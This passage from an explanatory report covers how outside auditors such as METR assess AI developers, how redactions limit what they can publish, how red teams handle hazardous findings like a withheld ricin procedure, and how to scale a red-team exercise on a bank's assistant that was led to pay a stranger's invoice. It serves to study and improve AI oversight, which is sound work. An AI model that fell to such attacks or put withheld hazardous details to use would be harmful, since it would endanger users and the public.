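### Outside auditors and confidentiality

How much an auditor can learn and publish depends on its agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed Anthropic's work under several agreements in 2026. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing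 from it.

For a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August.

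In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with both figures but sounded more certain than the private version.

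The difference mattered because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on progress doubling in speed (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

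In this case, Anthropic's doubts about an estimate appeared in the private report but not in the public one. METR could point this out because it had read both. Poor pooling wasn't the cause, since Anthropic had already put the doubts in writing. Although the case concerned an estimate rather than a failure mode, an auditor of a red team would likewise need the testers' logs as well as their report.

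METR had access to evidence that it could not show its readers. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. That is reasonable if the alternative was no assessment, but readers then have to take much of the report on trust.

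METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. Ines can give her testers the same right in their contracts, along with permission to speak to the risk committee. Ahmad and colleagues note that a developer may have to use its own staff where legal or intellectual-property concerns make outside testing impractical. The developer then needs no contract with an outside tester, but it also can't claim that the assessment is independent.

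### Knowledge that is dangerous to share

Merging all the testers' logs is a bad idea when the facts in them could help someone make a weapon. If six testers each have one part of a dangerous procedure, merging their logs reveals the danger but also gives all six the whole procedure.

An organiser can give most of the team only headings, such as "suggests a substitute for a controlled material", and let two people read the full logs. This makes connections easier to miss. If each reader has a 60% chance of spotting a connection, independently of the others, two readers will spot it 84% of the time and six more than 99% of the time. The organiser should therefore choose two readers from different fields, who are less likely to miss the same things.

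Feffer and colleagues' experiment produced usable information about ricin, so they cut off their published example before the working steps and offer the full set of attacks only to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers. Sinha and colleagues add that many weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, so red teams may need to wait longer before disclosing them.

### When a smaller effort is enough

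Thursday and Friday take up 12 of the six testers' 30 working days, or 40%, although Esi spends part of that time testing. If the bank had only two days, Ines should cut the discussion first. The testers could still work alone and hand in their logs, and one person could read them all. This would preserve the complete findings and leave some chance of spotting a chain.

A week is short for an outside evaluation. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which is twice as long. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window for government review of the most capable models. A developer under pressure to release could still consider two days of meetings excessive. Starting earlier would relieve that pressure, but some findings would then apply to a version that has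 since been replaced.

Two good specialists may be enough for a narrow question with a checkable answer. Once the bank's engineers have fixed the 23 failures, one security engineer can rerun the attacks and another can try variations. They don't need a debt adviser to check whether the assistant still pays a stranger's invoice. Ines would want the full procedure again if the bank gave the assistant a new tool, such as one for opening accounts, because the tool could interact with the assistant's existing behaviour in ways nobody has tested.
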